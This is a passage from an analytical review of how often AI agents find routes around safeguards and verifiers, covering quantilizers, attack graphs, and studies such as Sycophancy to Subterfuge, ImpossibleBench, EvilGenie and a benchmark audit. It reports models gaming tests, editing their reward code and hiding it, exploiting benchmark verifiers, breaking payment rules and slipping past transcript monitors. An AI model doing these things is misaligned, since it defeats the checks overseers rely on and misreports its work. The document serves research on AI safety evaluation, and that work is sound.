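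Belrose and Pope also imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk. They argue that even for a very large N, the system wouldn't pick a plan to hack its own server or blackmail the hospital, because the classifier wouldn't score such plans as the safest. It would pick something like having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

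This supports the view that such a planner rarely chooses elaborate circumvention plans. But never operating also satisfies the check without doing the work, and it takes one step. If Belrose and Pope are right, searching harder against a flawed verifier leads to short circumvention plans, as the plentiful view predicts for ordinary tasks.

A related argument for rarity is that searches start from things that already work. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to find. The protein for seeing green would be very hard to find from scratch, but it is fairly easy to reach from the protein for seeing red, which is about 96% similar. Success depends on whether small changes lead from one working thing to another, not on the size of the whole space. An agent that starts from ordinary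 ways of repairing a program will therefore mostly consider other ordinary repairs. However, a shortcut may be only a small change away from an ordinary repair, in which case, by the same reasoning, it would be easy to find.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, led to an exchange about how selection can make a rare property common. Its author suggested that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution still produced legs reliably because they were useful. Similarly, a circumvention plan that is rare among all plans, and among those a model first proposes, can become common if training rewards it.

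The unmodified model in Lyu, Zhao and Qin's experiment hardly ever proposed even a one-step route. But training can change how often a model proposes such routes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Averaged across models, the rate of exploits rose on all but one of the paper's evaluations. After training, the models also mentioned features of the environment that made an exploit possible more often. So if one model rarely proposes such routes, we can't assume that its successor will be the same.

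### Stopping at the first plan that works

Even a planner that sometimes proposes circumvention plans may seldom choose one. Suppose it draws plans independently, checks each one, and carries out the first that is good enough. On each draw, it proposes a successful circumvention plan with probability c and a successful compliant plan with probability s. Otherwise it draws again. The chance that it ends up with a circumvention plan is

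c + (1 − c − s)c + (1 − c − s)²c + … = c / (c + s).

This is the share of successful plans that circumvent safeguards, weighted by how often the planner proposes each one. If c is 0.001 and s is 0.2, the planner chooses a circumvention plan about 0.5% of the time.

Now suppose that only the stopping rule changes, so that the planner draws 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest score. If circumvention plans score higher than compliant ones, it will choose one whenever it has drawn at least one, which happens about 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a more extreme result about agents that learn from rewards. Even if the observed reward is false in at most two states, an agent that maximises it may settle permanently on one of the worst states. Rarity gives little protection against a planner that searches thoroughly for the highest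 score.

Stopping early helps only while honest plans are easy to find. If s falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the planner chooses a circumvention plan half the time. Setting a higher standard for "good enough" has the same effect if fewer honest plans meet it.

The formula also assumes that the planner draws plans in random order. A planner that first tries the plans requiring the least effort will reach a two-step shortcut before a 50-step repair, even if there are a thousand such repairs and only one shortcut. That planner is more likely to circumvent safeguards if it stops at the first success than if it compares several successful plans and chooses the best-documented one. Real agents have limited time and computing power, which gives them a reason to look for low-effort plans first.

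### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer turns the idea of stopping short of the best plan into a guarantee. Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, and she presented the idea at a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, which is how well it expects them to serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01).

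Here an "action" can be a whole plan. Suppose a draw from the base distribution is a circumvention plan with probability p. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. The quantilizer gives every other plan a probability of zero and divides the base probabilities of the top plans by q, so that they add up to one. The circumvention plans among them had a total base probability of at most p, so the quantilizer picks one with probability at most

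p / q.

If p is 0.000001 and q is 0.01, this probability is at most 0.0001. It reaches that figure only if every circumvention plan ranks in the top 1%. The bound holds even if no one can recognise a circumvention plan or knows how highly such plans score. Taylor proves the same bound for expected costs, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times the expected cost of the base distribution.

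The bound provides no guarantee once p reaches q. If 1% of the plans in the base distribution circumvent a safeguard and q is also 1%, then p / q is 1, which is true of any probability's upper limit. In the worst case, circumvention plans fill the entire top 1% and the quantilizer picks one every time. A base distribution copied from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with its exploit rate of 13.9%, would provide no guarantee for q = 0.1. The argument shows that limited selection keeps circumvention plans fairly rare if they are rare in the base distribution, but it can't show that they are rare to begin with.

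Harder tasks require more selection. If only one in 10,000 plans drawn from the base distribution succeeds, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.0001 to succeed reliably. With p still at 0.000001, the bound rises to 1%. This is the stopping formula in another form, because a planner that accepts the first success is a quantilizer whose q equals c + s, the total probability of success. Its chance of choosing a circumvention plan is exactly c / q.

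The argument also covers a planner that draws N plans from the base distribution and keeps the best one, provided that someone knows p. Such a planner can't pick a circumvention plan unless it draws one, and the chance of that is at most N × p. With a hundred draws and p = 0.000001, the chance is at most 0.0001, the same figure as for q = 0.01.

Estimating p is difficult. If a model produces no circumvention plans in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that p is below 0.000001 would take about three million trials without such a plan, repeated in every environment where p might differ.

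The guarantee also weakens when the system makes many decisions. If the chance of a circumvention plan is 0.0001 per decision, the chance of at least one in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. The factors also multiply if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.01 at each of five steps, the bound on a complete plan is 100^5, or ten billion, times its base rate, which is useless unless that base rate is below one in ten billion. According to MIRI's account, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and much depends on the choice of base distribution.

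MIRI claims that a quantilizer has one advantage over a system that accepts any plan that is good enough. Such a system might build a second system that maximises the same goal, since this would meet the standard very effectively. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if the base distribution makes building a maximiser very improbable.

*Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, a forum discussion, describes Taylor's optimality theorem as the more important result. If all we know about the costs is that the base policy keeps them low on average, no other method gets more reward for the same limit on worst-case expected cost. The discussion also compares quantilizers with a penalty, common in training from human feedback, for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty applies to an average over everything the model does, so it doesn't cap how much more likely any single event can become.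 The usual measure of this distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be as low as 1 while the probability of a one-in-a-million event rises to nearly 10%. A quantilizer that moves at most that far makes no event more than 2.7 times as likely. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to an author replying to readers in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Reward tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials

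An experiment from 2024 gives some early support to the view that such plans are rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks in which a model could earn reward dishonestly. The models had been trained to be helpful but had not had the usual training to be harmless. The series began with telling users what they wanted to hear and went on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the last task, used only for testing, a model could change the code that calculated its reward. According to Ozer and colleagues, models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and tried to hide it in seven of them.

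Denison and colleagues had already rewarded the models for easier kinds of cheating, so a rate of one in 728 is low. These models seldom went on from the cheating they had learned to changing their own reward code. The rate doesn't measure how hard that change was to make, because a model may have noticed the opportunity and not taken it. Ozer and colleagues treat the figure as an example of how often a multi-stage chain is completed, and compare it with their simulated rates. That seems mistaken, because the earlier tasks were stages of training that the models didn't have to pass again in each trial.

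The trials also gave each model only one attempt. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reused the tasks with OpenAI models that had gone through the usual safety training and had no practice in cheating. After each failure, the model was shown its reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again with its earlier attempts still in context. On the harder of the two checklist tasks, GPT-4o mini had never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but with feedback it cheated in 2% of runs. Even at the highest single-attempt rate consistent with the earlier result, about 3 in 10,000, it would take nearly 70 independent attempts to reach 2%. The other models' rates rose from just above zero to as high as 97%.

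Denison and colleagues had speculated that such behaviour might be too complex for a model to discover by exploring. McKee-Reid and colleagues showed that, for the checklist tasks, a few rounds of feedback can be enough. They also point out that the tasks offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so a model that kept trying could succeed only by cheating. Later agents have cheated far more often, by easier routes and without such feedback, as GPT-5 did in *ImpossibleBench*.

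On the last task, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini changed its reward code in any run with feedback alone. GPT-4o mini did so only after McKee-Reid and colleagues had trained it on successful cheating from the earlier tasks. This happened in two of three repetitions of the training, and very rarely in each.

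## The view that environment, safeguard and affordances decide

The remaining view is that the number and length of circumvention plans depend on the circumstances. That claim is easy to make, so it is useful only if people can identify the relevant features before running the agent.

### Nine versions of one argument

Replying to Wentworth in the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Richard Ngo wanted to know where the argument about lists of plans begins to hold. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout the dialogue with other tasks, ranging from winning a chess game against a grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The tasks in between include writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the USA. The argument has the same structure in all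 nine versions, including the one about cancer.

Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Something must therefore change between these cases, and we can't tell from Wentworth's argument where it changes.

Another commenter guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the real world, so it probably takes a dangerous system. A reply asked why the line between safe and dangerous should fall there and not at tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard. Someone else agreed that nobody knows the threshold but thought some tasks must lie above it.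 An algorithm that only trades shares might found a billion-dollar company, but a company that must sell a real product against established competitors needs a system that can outwit people.

For ordinary safeguards, isolation seems the more useful of the two ideas. One commenter pointed out that chess programs behave as we want because programmers can describe the whole search space and give the program no means of doing anything else. Another imagined a player who consults an oracle between moves and asks for the plan most likely to win. The oracle might suggest a casual remark that lets the grandmaster know it has found out about an affair. A program that can output only legal moves cannot cheat through its output. Letting it output any sentence would give it many ways to cheat, some of them a single step long, even with the same game and opponent.

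Several people objected that a powerful enough optimiser would be dangerous even when given the chess task. Ngo agreed, but he was asking about the first systems able to do each task. He hoped that, relative to people, these systems would be much better at science than at taking over the world. His question remains open. A similar question applies to safeguards, because an environment that isolates one agent may fail to isolate a more capable one.

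### Rich domains

Yudkowsky's concept of a rich domain, one of his preconditions for the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, makes the idea of isolation more precise. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and that its known mechanics do not let us easily prove that some event cannot happen or that some goal is out of reach.

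The entry orders its examples from narrow to rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe is richer than logical go, even though tic-tac-toe is a much easier game, because the real-world version includes the players and their surroundings, which the logical version leaves out.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* treats chess between people in a room the same way. A player can choose moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, but can also bribe or drug the opponent, bribe the referees, or switch pieces when nobody is looking. Physical influence alone is not enough for a plan, however. A pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational effect on the moon, but according to the page, this effect is useless because not even an AI could control it.

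Calling a domain rich means that we can't rule out routes we haven't thought of. The domain may still contain few routes, or none that a particular agent can use. Richness therefore gives developers a reason to distrust their own list of routes, but it is weaker support for the plentiful view than it first appears. It also suggests a rough ranking of environments. A puzzle program that accepts only a digit from one to nine is close to logical tic-tac-toe, while a command line with a network connection is much closer to the Internet.

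### Attack graphs

Network security engineers describe the routes through an environment more exactly, using attack graphs. Each node in the graph is a state, such as which machines the attacker controls, and each edge is a step from one state to another. A route is a path from the starting state to one that the defender wants to prevent.

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2014) reviews several ways of measuring these graphs. One early measure was the length of the shortest path. Later researchers objected that this ignores the number of paths and proposed counting them, while others averaged their lengths. Wang and colleagues think the main weakness of this early work is that it generally ignores how likely or severe each flaw is. A defender also wants to know the smallest set of steps to block so that no path remains.

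Suppose an attacker must pass ten stages, with two working options at each, and then one gate. There are 2^10, or 1,024, routes of 11 steps each, and closing the gate removes them all. Here is that environment beside two others:

| Environment | Routes | Shortest route | Smallest set of closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stages with two options each, then one gate | 1,024 | 11 steps | 1 |
| The same ten stages without a gate | 1,024 | 10 steps | 2 |
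| Three unrelated one-step routes | 3 | 1 step | 3 |

The environment with only three routes needs the most closures, so having many routes does not necessarily make them hard to close. The three-route environment is also by far the easiest to get through. A planner that chooses blindly among ten options at each step finds one of the three short routes 30% of the time, but finds one of the 1,024 gated routes only about once in a hundred million tries.

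The minimum number of steps a defender must block to close every route depends on how many routes are independent. If the defender can block each step separately, and each step requires only the state before it, this minimum equals the largest number of routes that have no step in common. This is Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory. All 1,024 gated routes share the gate, so blocking the gate is enough. Without the gate, a route that takes the first option at every stage shares no step with one that takes the second, so the defender must block at least two steps.

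The example also shows when to expect a nearest unblocked strategy. If the defender blocks one option at one stage, 512 routes remain, all as short as the blocked ones. Blocking one option at every stage takes ten closures and still leaves a route. Blocking the gate leaves no nearby route for a search to find. Even in the same environment and against the same planner, whether a patch only moves the problem therefore depends on where it is placed.

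In real networks, one flaw often provides several steps, for instance because many machines run the same program. Finding the smallest set of measures that blocks every route is then NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing convert this problem into the minimum hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from every route. Suppose one route needs flaws A and B, another needs A and C, and a third needs B and C. Fixing any one flaw leaves one route open, but fixing any two closes all three.

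In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha proves that the two problems are equally hard and gives a fast approximate method with a guaranteed bound on its error. The paper also assigns likelihoods to attacks and computes an intruder's chance of success, so a defender can compare the cost of a measure with the risk it removes. These methods can test the view only on a graph that somebody has drawn. In the example, closing the gate works because we assumed that no path goes around it.

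### Counting the flaws nobody knows about

An attack graph built from known flaws contains no paths once the defender has fixed them all, no matter how fragile the network is. Wang and colleagues designed their metric for this situation, and it counts zero-day flaws, which are flaws the defenders have not yet discovered. They assume the worst case, that nobody can measure how likely such flaws are, and find the smallest number of different ones, k, that an attacker would need at the same time. A network with a higher k is safer.

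The example network has two internal machines and a firewall that blocks outside connections to the second. Neither of the two configurations compared has a known flaw, so ordinary analysis rates them as equally secure. Under the default configuration, an attacker has three possible routes to the second machine. Two of them require two unknown flaws each. The third requires only one, because both machines run the same remote-login program and the attacker can use the same flaw twice, so k is one. If the administrator restricts who may connect to the first machine's login program, this route also requires a second flaw, and k rises to two.

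The one-flaw route has two steps, so depth and k are different quantities. If any given program has a 10% chance of containing an unknown flaw, a two-step route is open 10% of the time when both steps rely on the same flaw, and 1% of the time when they rely on independent flaws. A second layer of identical software may therefore add a step to the attack without adding much protection.

Like the length of the shortest route, k leaves out how many such routes there are. We can see the effect by extending these invented probabilities to the whole example. Every route needs the flaw in the login program. Under the default configuration, the probability that at least one route is open is 10%. Under the restricted one, the attacker also needs a flaw in at least one of three other programs, so the probability is 10% × (1 − 0.9³), or about 2.7%. That is nearly three times the 1% we would expect from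 a single route that needs two flaws.

Wang and colleagues point out that a defender needs a higher k when more unknown flaws are available to attackers. An agent that is good at discovering flaws also raises the k needed, so a k that is high enough against one model may not be high enough against its successor. The metric also focuses on services that an attacker can reach over the network and models the programs inside each machine only roughly. But an AI agent usually starts inside one of the machines, with permission to run code there.

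### What each kind of safeguard removes

Safeguards differ in which plans they remove and where they leave routes open.

| Safeguard | Plans it removes | Where routes may remain |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden acts | Those that use a listed act | Any harmful act that nobody listed |
| List of permitted acts | Those that use an unlisted act | Combinations of permitted acts, and flaws in them |
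| Missing affordance | Those that need the affordance | Other affordances that serve the same purpose |
| Check on results | Those whose results fail the check | Bad results that pass |
| Formal proof | Those that would break the proved property | Anything that violates the proof's assumptions |

A list of forbidden acts works well in a domain narrow enough for developers to examine completely. In a rich domain, developers have to describe a complicated boundary. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which is a simple idea to people but covers an extremely irregular set of molecules, so a list of known poisons will miss many others. Allowing only ten known foods avoids this problem but excludes almost everything else that is safe to eat.

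The difference between listing forbidden acts and listing permitted ones grows when an agent gains new abilities. Suppose an update gives it 1,000 new acts, 50 of them harmful. A list of forbidden acts written before the update stops none of the 50 unless its categories cover them, while a list of permitted acts stops all 50 along with the 950 harmless ones. Yudkowsky prefers permitted strategies because they block new harmful acts by default, but developers may not follow his advice because they would lose the harmless acts too. Permitted acts can also combine into something the developers meant to prevent, such as two payments that are each under a limit but together exceed it.

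Telling an agent not to use an affordance works only if the agent obeys, because the affordance is still available. Removing the affordance stops even an agent that would have ignored the instruction, but it also rules out any compliant plan that used the affordance.

A check on results can stop plans that nobody foresaw, because it applies however the agent reached the result. But where developers cannot specify a good result exactly, the check has gaps that a plan could exploit.

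A formal proof is the most demanding of the five. Developers specify what a program must do, and a computer checks each step of a proof that the code does it. The guarantee holds only if the specification, the checking tools and the software and hardware underneath are all correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several machines and found 16 bugs, although each system had a machine-checked proof.

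None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network, two were in the specifications, and three were in the verification tools. Two of the three tool bugs could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs. The researchers also reviewed known bugs in unverified systems and found many protocol bugs even in mature ones, so proof seems to have removed the kind of bug it addresses.

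The remaining bugs were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so defenders can concentrate their testing there. The researchers' test kit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But the study covered only three research prototypes, and the researchers did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware. Not all 16 bugs are circumvention routes, either. Most were reliability failures, such as crashes after a delayed or partial message, and the researchers list a client's input as the trigger for only two.

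Proof is practical for a safeguard that developers can define exactly, such as a rule that one process may never write to another's files. It helps much less when the goal is software that does what the customer needs, because a proof can only show that the software meets its specification, which may be wrong.

### Experiments that vary the environment

If the environment matters as much as this view claims, the same model should behave very differently in different settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an early example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on HCAST, a larger and more varied suite. METR suggested that this was partly because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. The suites also differ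 in many other ways, including the kind of work and how they score it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent check, done as a one-week project for an AI safety course. A language model judge classified all ten of o3's runs on a single RE-Bench task as reward hacking. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but an instruction with more information about the situation reduced the number to three in ten, even though the task and the model were the same. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but a drop from ten to three is still unlikely to be chance.

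Zhong and colleagues varied one feature at a time in *ImpossibleBench*. They started with 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software projects, and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. They made two altered versions of each task, one that changed the expected answer in a single test and one that added a test contradicting an existing one. A language model wrote the changes. For the software projects, the researchers discarded any altered task whose tests still passed with the original repair or with no repair. Models could submit up to ten times per run and see which tests had failed.

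On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the version with a single wrong answer and 54% of the time in the version with contradictory tests. Contradictory tests may be harder to pass even by cheating, or they may make it more obvious to the model that something is wrong.

The researchers also tried giving models read-only access to the tests. Unlike hiding the tests, this preserved honest performance. It also stopped models from editing the tests, one of the four kinds of cheating the researchers had identified. How much this helped depended on the model. On the contradictory software tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude models, while GPT-5 and o3 each used all four kinds more than 14% of the time. Read-only access was therefore very effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but it left the other three kinds of cheating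 open. Blocking one kind of cheating can remove most of the plans one model tends to propose but far fewer of another's, even when both could cheat in the same ways.

Instructions also had different effects in different environments. On the puzzles, the strictest wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating. On the software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under strict wording, compared with 66% under looser wording. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 50% and 55%. A developer who had tested the wording only on puzzles would have greatly overestimated its effect on larger projects.

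Telling models that they could end a run by flagging a faulty task for a human worked much better on these projects, at least for the OpenAI models. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The models could still cheat in the same ways, but they now had a permitted way to end a task that they could not honestly complete. This suggests that much of the OpenAI models' cheating depended on not having that option.

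Other changes had smaller effects. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Giving models more tools also generally increased cheating, but the main exception was o3 on the puzzles.

In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which seems to conflict with the finding by Roth and colleagues that hack rates usually rise with difficulty. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut. The two findings are compatible if difficulty has two effects. It makes honest plans fail, which raises the share of successes that come from cheating, and it makes shortcuts harder to find. The altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be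 passed honestly at any level of difficulty, so only the second effect can appear. This is an interpretation, since the researchers compared different tasks and did not make the same task harder.

The environment also affected how well a monitor worked. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to identify cheating from transcripts. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, where some of the cheating models offered plausible justifications. A safeguard's detection rate should therefore be reported with the environment in which it was measured.

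*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested a single affordance, the ability to make payments. It used a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and attempts to split larger payments. Over 1,500 trials, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same requests both as chatbots that could only write and as agents that could make transfers. Some requests were ambiguous, required arithmetic, claimed authority or described an emergency, but none were attacks.

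As an agent, Llama broke or tried to break the rules on 63% of plain requests, 85% of ambiguous ones and 12% of emergencies. Mistral's rates were 0%, 76% and 18%. The researchers contrast these figures with a rate of zero for the chatbots, but the chatbots had no means of making a transfer, so their rate had to be zero. It is more informative to compare what each model advised as a chatbot with what it did as an agent. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules as a chatbot, yet it often broke them as an agent. Mistral gave such advice in up to 18% of chatbot trials, depending on the kind of request, which contradicts the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly.

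Yu and colleagues also report that, on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of trials when the bank blocked forbidden transfers, but completed one in 41% when the bank allowed them. They conclude that blocking hides many attempts. That may well be true, but these figures do not measure it, because the bank did not block violations in the trials that produced the 41%. Llama must have behaved differently in the two settings, or some of its transfers failed for other reasons.

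Both models are small and old compared with the agents of 2026, and the study covers only one task, which the researchers designed as a stress test, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems. The results for plain requests still suggest that circumstances do not fully decide what a model does. Llama and Mistral had the same bank, rules and tools, but one broke the rules in 63% of trials and the other never did.

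## How many tested environments contain a short route

Depending on which of the three views is right, most environments should contain a short circumvention plan, few should, or the share should vary by kind of environment. Benchmarks for AI agents are convenient for testing this because each one contains many separate tasks with verifiers, and researchers can tell an agent to attack them all.

### An audit of 1,968 tasks

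Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line, for example to configure a service or train a model. They gave each task's description to three leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told them to find a way past the verifier without solving the task. The models could not see the verifier's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 13 of 89.

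A model that has been told to cheat may solve the task honestly anyway, so the researchers had a language model judge every run that passed. It classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks, and the researchers discarded the rest. They checked by hand the first 49 environments with a run classified as a hack and found no false positives. If those 49 are typical, we can be 95% confident that the judge was wrong about fewer than 6% of the 323 environments, or about 20.

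This filter mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Terminal Wrench*, the dataset paper for the same audit, Claude produced 1,027 of the 1,216 honest solutions, and these made up nearly half of its passing runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 38 in 1,533 passing runs. Without the filter, the audit would have counted some tasks as hackable just because Claude had solved them honestly.

*Terminal Wrench*, from April 2026, counts 331 hackable environments, 14 of them in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the June paper counts 323 and 13. Both report the same 3,632 hack runs, so the difference probably comes from how a few environments were classified. The figure of 1,968 counts some tasks twice because the benchmarks overlap. The 323 environments are 17.4% of the distinct tasks.

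The rate ranged across benchmarks from 9 of 70 tasks (12.9%) in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 48 of 200 (24%) in Terminal-Bench-Pro. About 70% of the tasks came from one benchmark, SETA, so the overall rate mostly reflects SETA.

Many of the hackable tasks had several distinct routes. Zhong and colleagues describe one task with three routes, where closing any one leaves the other two open. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests a general reason. A verifier reduces a complicated aim to a simple score, so it gives many different kinds of behaviour the same score. Routes therefore seem unevenly distributed, with several in some environments and none that the models could find in most others.

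### Which routes the search could find

The audit did not count the steps in each route, but its hack rate gives some idea of how hard the routes were to find. In the confirmed environments, 58% of the runs in the dataset ended in a hack. That overstates the rate for a new environment, because the researchers kept only environments where an attack had already worked. Still, most of the routes were evidently not hard for these models to find.

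The search would have missed many harder routes. In its first stage, the audit averaged about 21 trials per task. If every task had 21 independent trials, the models would find a route at least once with the following probabilities:

| Chance of finding the route in one trial | Chance of finding it in 21 trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The 16% is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a route that these models could find easily, and a lower bound on the share with any route. Capable models that were trying to cheat failed on about five in six tasks, despite some 20 attempts at each. Those failures indicate what these models could do unaided, but they are weak evidence that the remaining tasks had no route.

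A later experiment in the June paper suggests that many of them did. Zhong and colleagues selected 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that a model could solve honestly. The audit had classified 28 of them (36%) as hackable, so they were not a typical sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the original version of each task three more times, again without seeing the verifier, and passed at least once on 43 of them (55.8%). Some of these passes were honest solutions, but a judge classified only 10% of the passing attacks in the whole experiment as legitimate, which is probably too few to explain the difference between 28 and 43.

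The researchers also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight previously published ideas for getting past the verifier. With one attempt per idea on each task, the success rate on the original tasks ranged from 17.1% to 87.3%, depending on the idea. Even if some of these successes were honest solutions, most of the tasks had a route past the verifier that models had often missed when searching on their own.

Zhong and colleagues report that the most effective of the eight ideas was also the most sophisticated. A model that already had the idea could complete the route easily, but a model without it would have had to invent it first. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that routes are common than that they are short.

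### The Berkeley audit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, gave the searcher much more information. The researchers' program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, including its verifier, list the flaws and build a working exploit. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks with 8,614 tasks, covering software repair, web browsing and other computer work. On nine of the ten, BenchJack's exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it got past the verifier on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

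Each exploit had to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Ordinary agents could therefore take the same routes, although they would have to find them without first reading the verifier's code.

Terminal-Bench was among the nine benchmarks, apparently with the same 89 tasks that Zhong and colleagues audited. One audit found routes in 15% of the tasks and the other in at least 90%. The searchers had different information and found different kinds of route. *Terminal Wrench* describes its routes as specific to each task, whereas BenchJack's exploit for Terminal-Bench used a weakness in how the benchmark runs and scores all its tasks.

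The Berkeley researchers also found that most of the 219 flaws BenchJack reported affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Some of these flaws are harmless unless they occur together with others, so 219 is not a count of routes. BenchJack produced ten working exploits, one per benchmark.

Routes look more common in these results if we count hackable environments than if we count distinct routes. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is a nine-line file that works on almost all of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It relies on the same weakness each time, so it is one route, but it makes nearly 500 environments hackable. The benchmark's designers may be able to remove it from all of them with one change, whereas they would need hundreds of changes if each task had its own route.

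### Verifiers and stronger safeguards

Both audits tested verifiers, most of which were written to check honest attempts. *Terminal Wrench* describes a growing market for tasks with such verifiers, with pressure to ship quickly and often no thorough review of how an agent might cheat. We should expect more flaws in these verifiers than in a safeguard that security engineers designed to withstand attack.

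The kinds of hack in *Terminal Wrench* also limit how far the results apply. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hack runs, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but had no real logic in it. These agents exploited incomplete tests, so we can't infer from them how often an agent could get past a withheld permission or a block on its network access. The audits are more relevant to developers who check an agent's work with quickly written tests, which probably have similar gaps.

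Both audits also used elicited search, so neither 16% nor 90% is an estimate of how often agents cheat unprompted.

### High rates on ImpossibleBench and low rates on EvilGenie

Rates of unprompted cheating vary even more than the audit results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two existing benchmarks for reward hacking, with 100 samples each. All four models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of those in EvilGenie.

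*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let agents read and edit most of the tests for 154 hard programming problems, so every problem has a very short route. Agents can normally read and edit the tests in *ImpossibleBench* too. The gap between 2% and 78% therefore can't be due to a difference in how many of the environments contain a route.

The main difference is that an honest agent can pass most EvilGenie problems but none of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly distinguishes testing whether a model will fabricate a solution when no honest one exists from testing whether it will take a shortcut when an honest solution exists.

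Nine of the EvilGenie problems come closer to the *ImpossibleBench* condition, because their tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents from 2025 and found much higher hack rates on these nine problems than on the other 145:

| Agent | 145 ordinary problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44% |
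| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22% |

There were only nine ambiguous problems, so these percentages represent four, three and two hacks. But the rates for all three agents changed in the same direction between the two groups, even though the agents had the same access to the tests in both.

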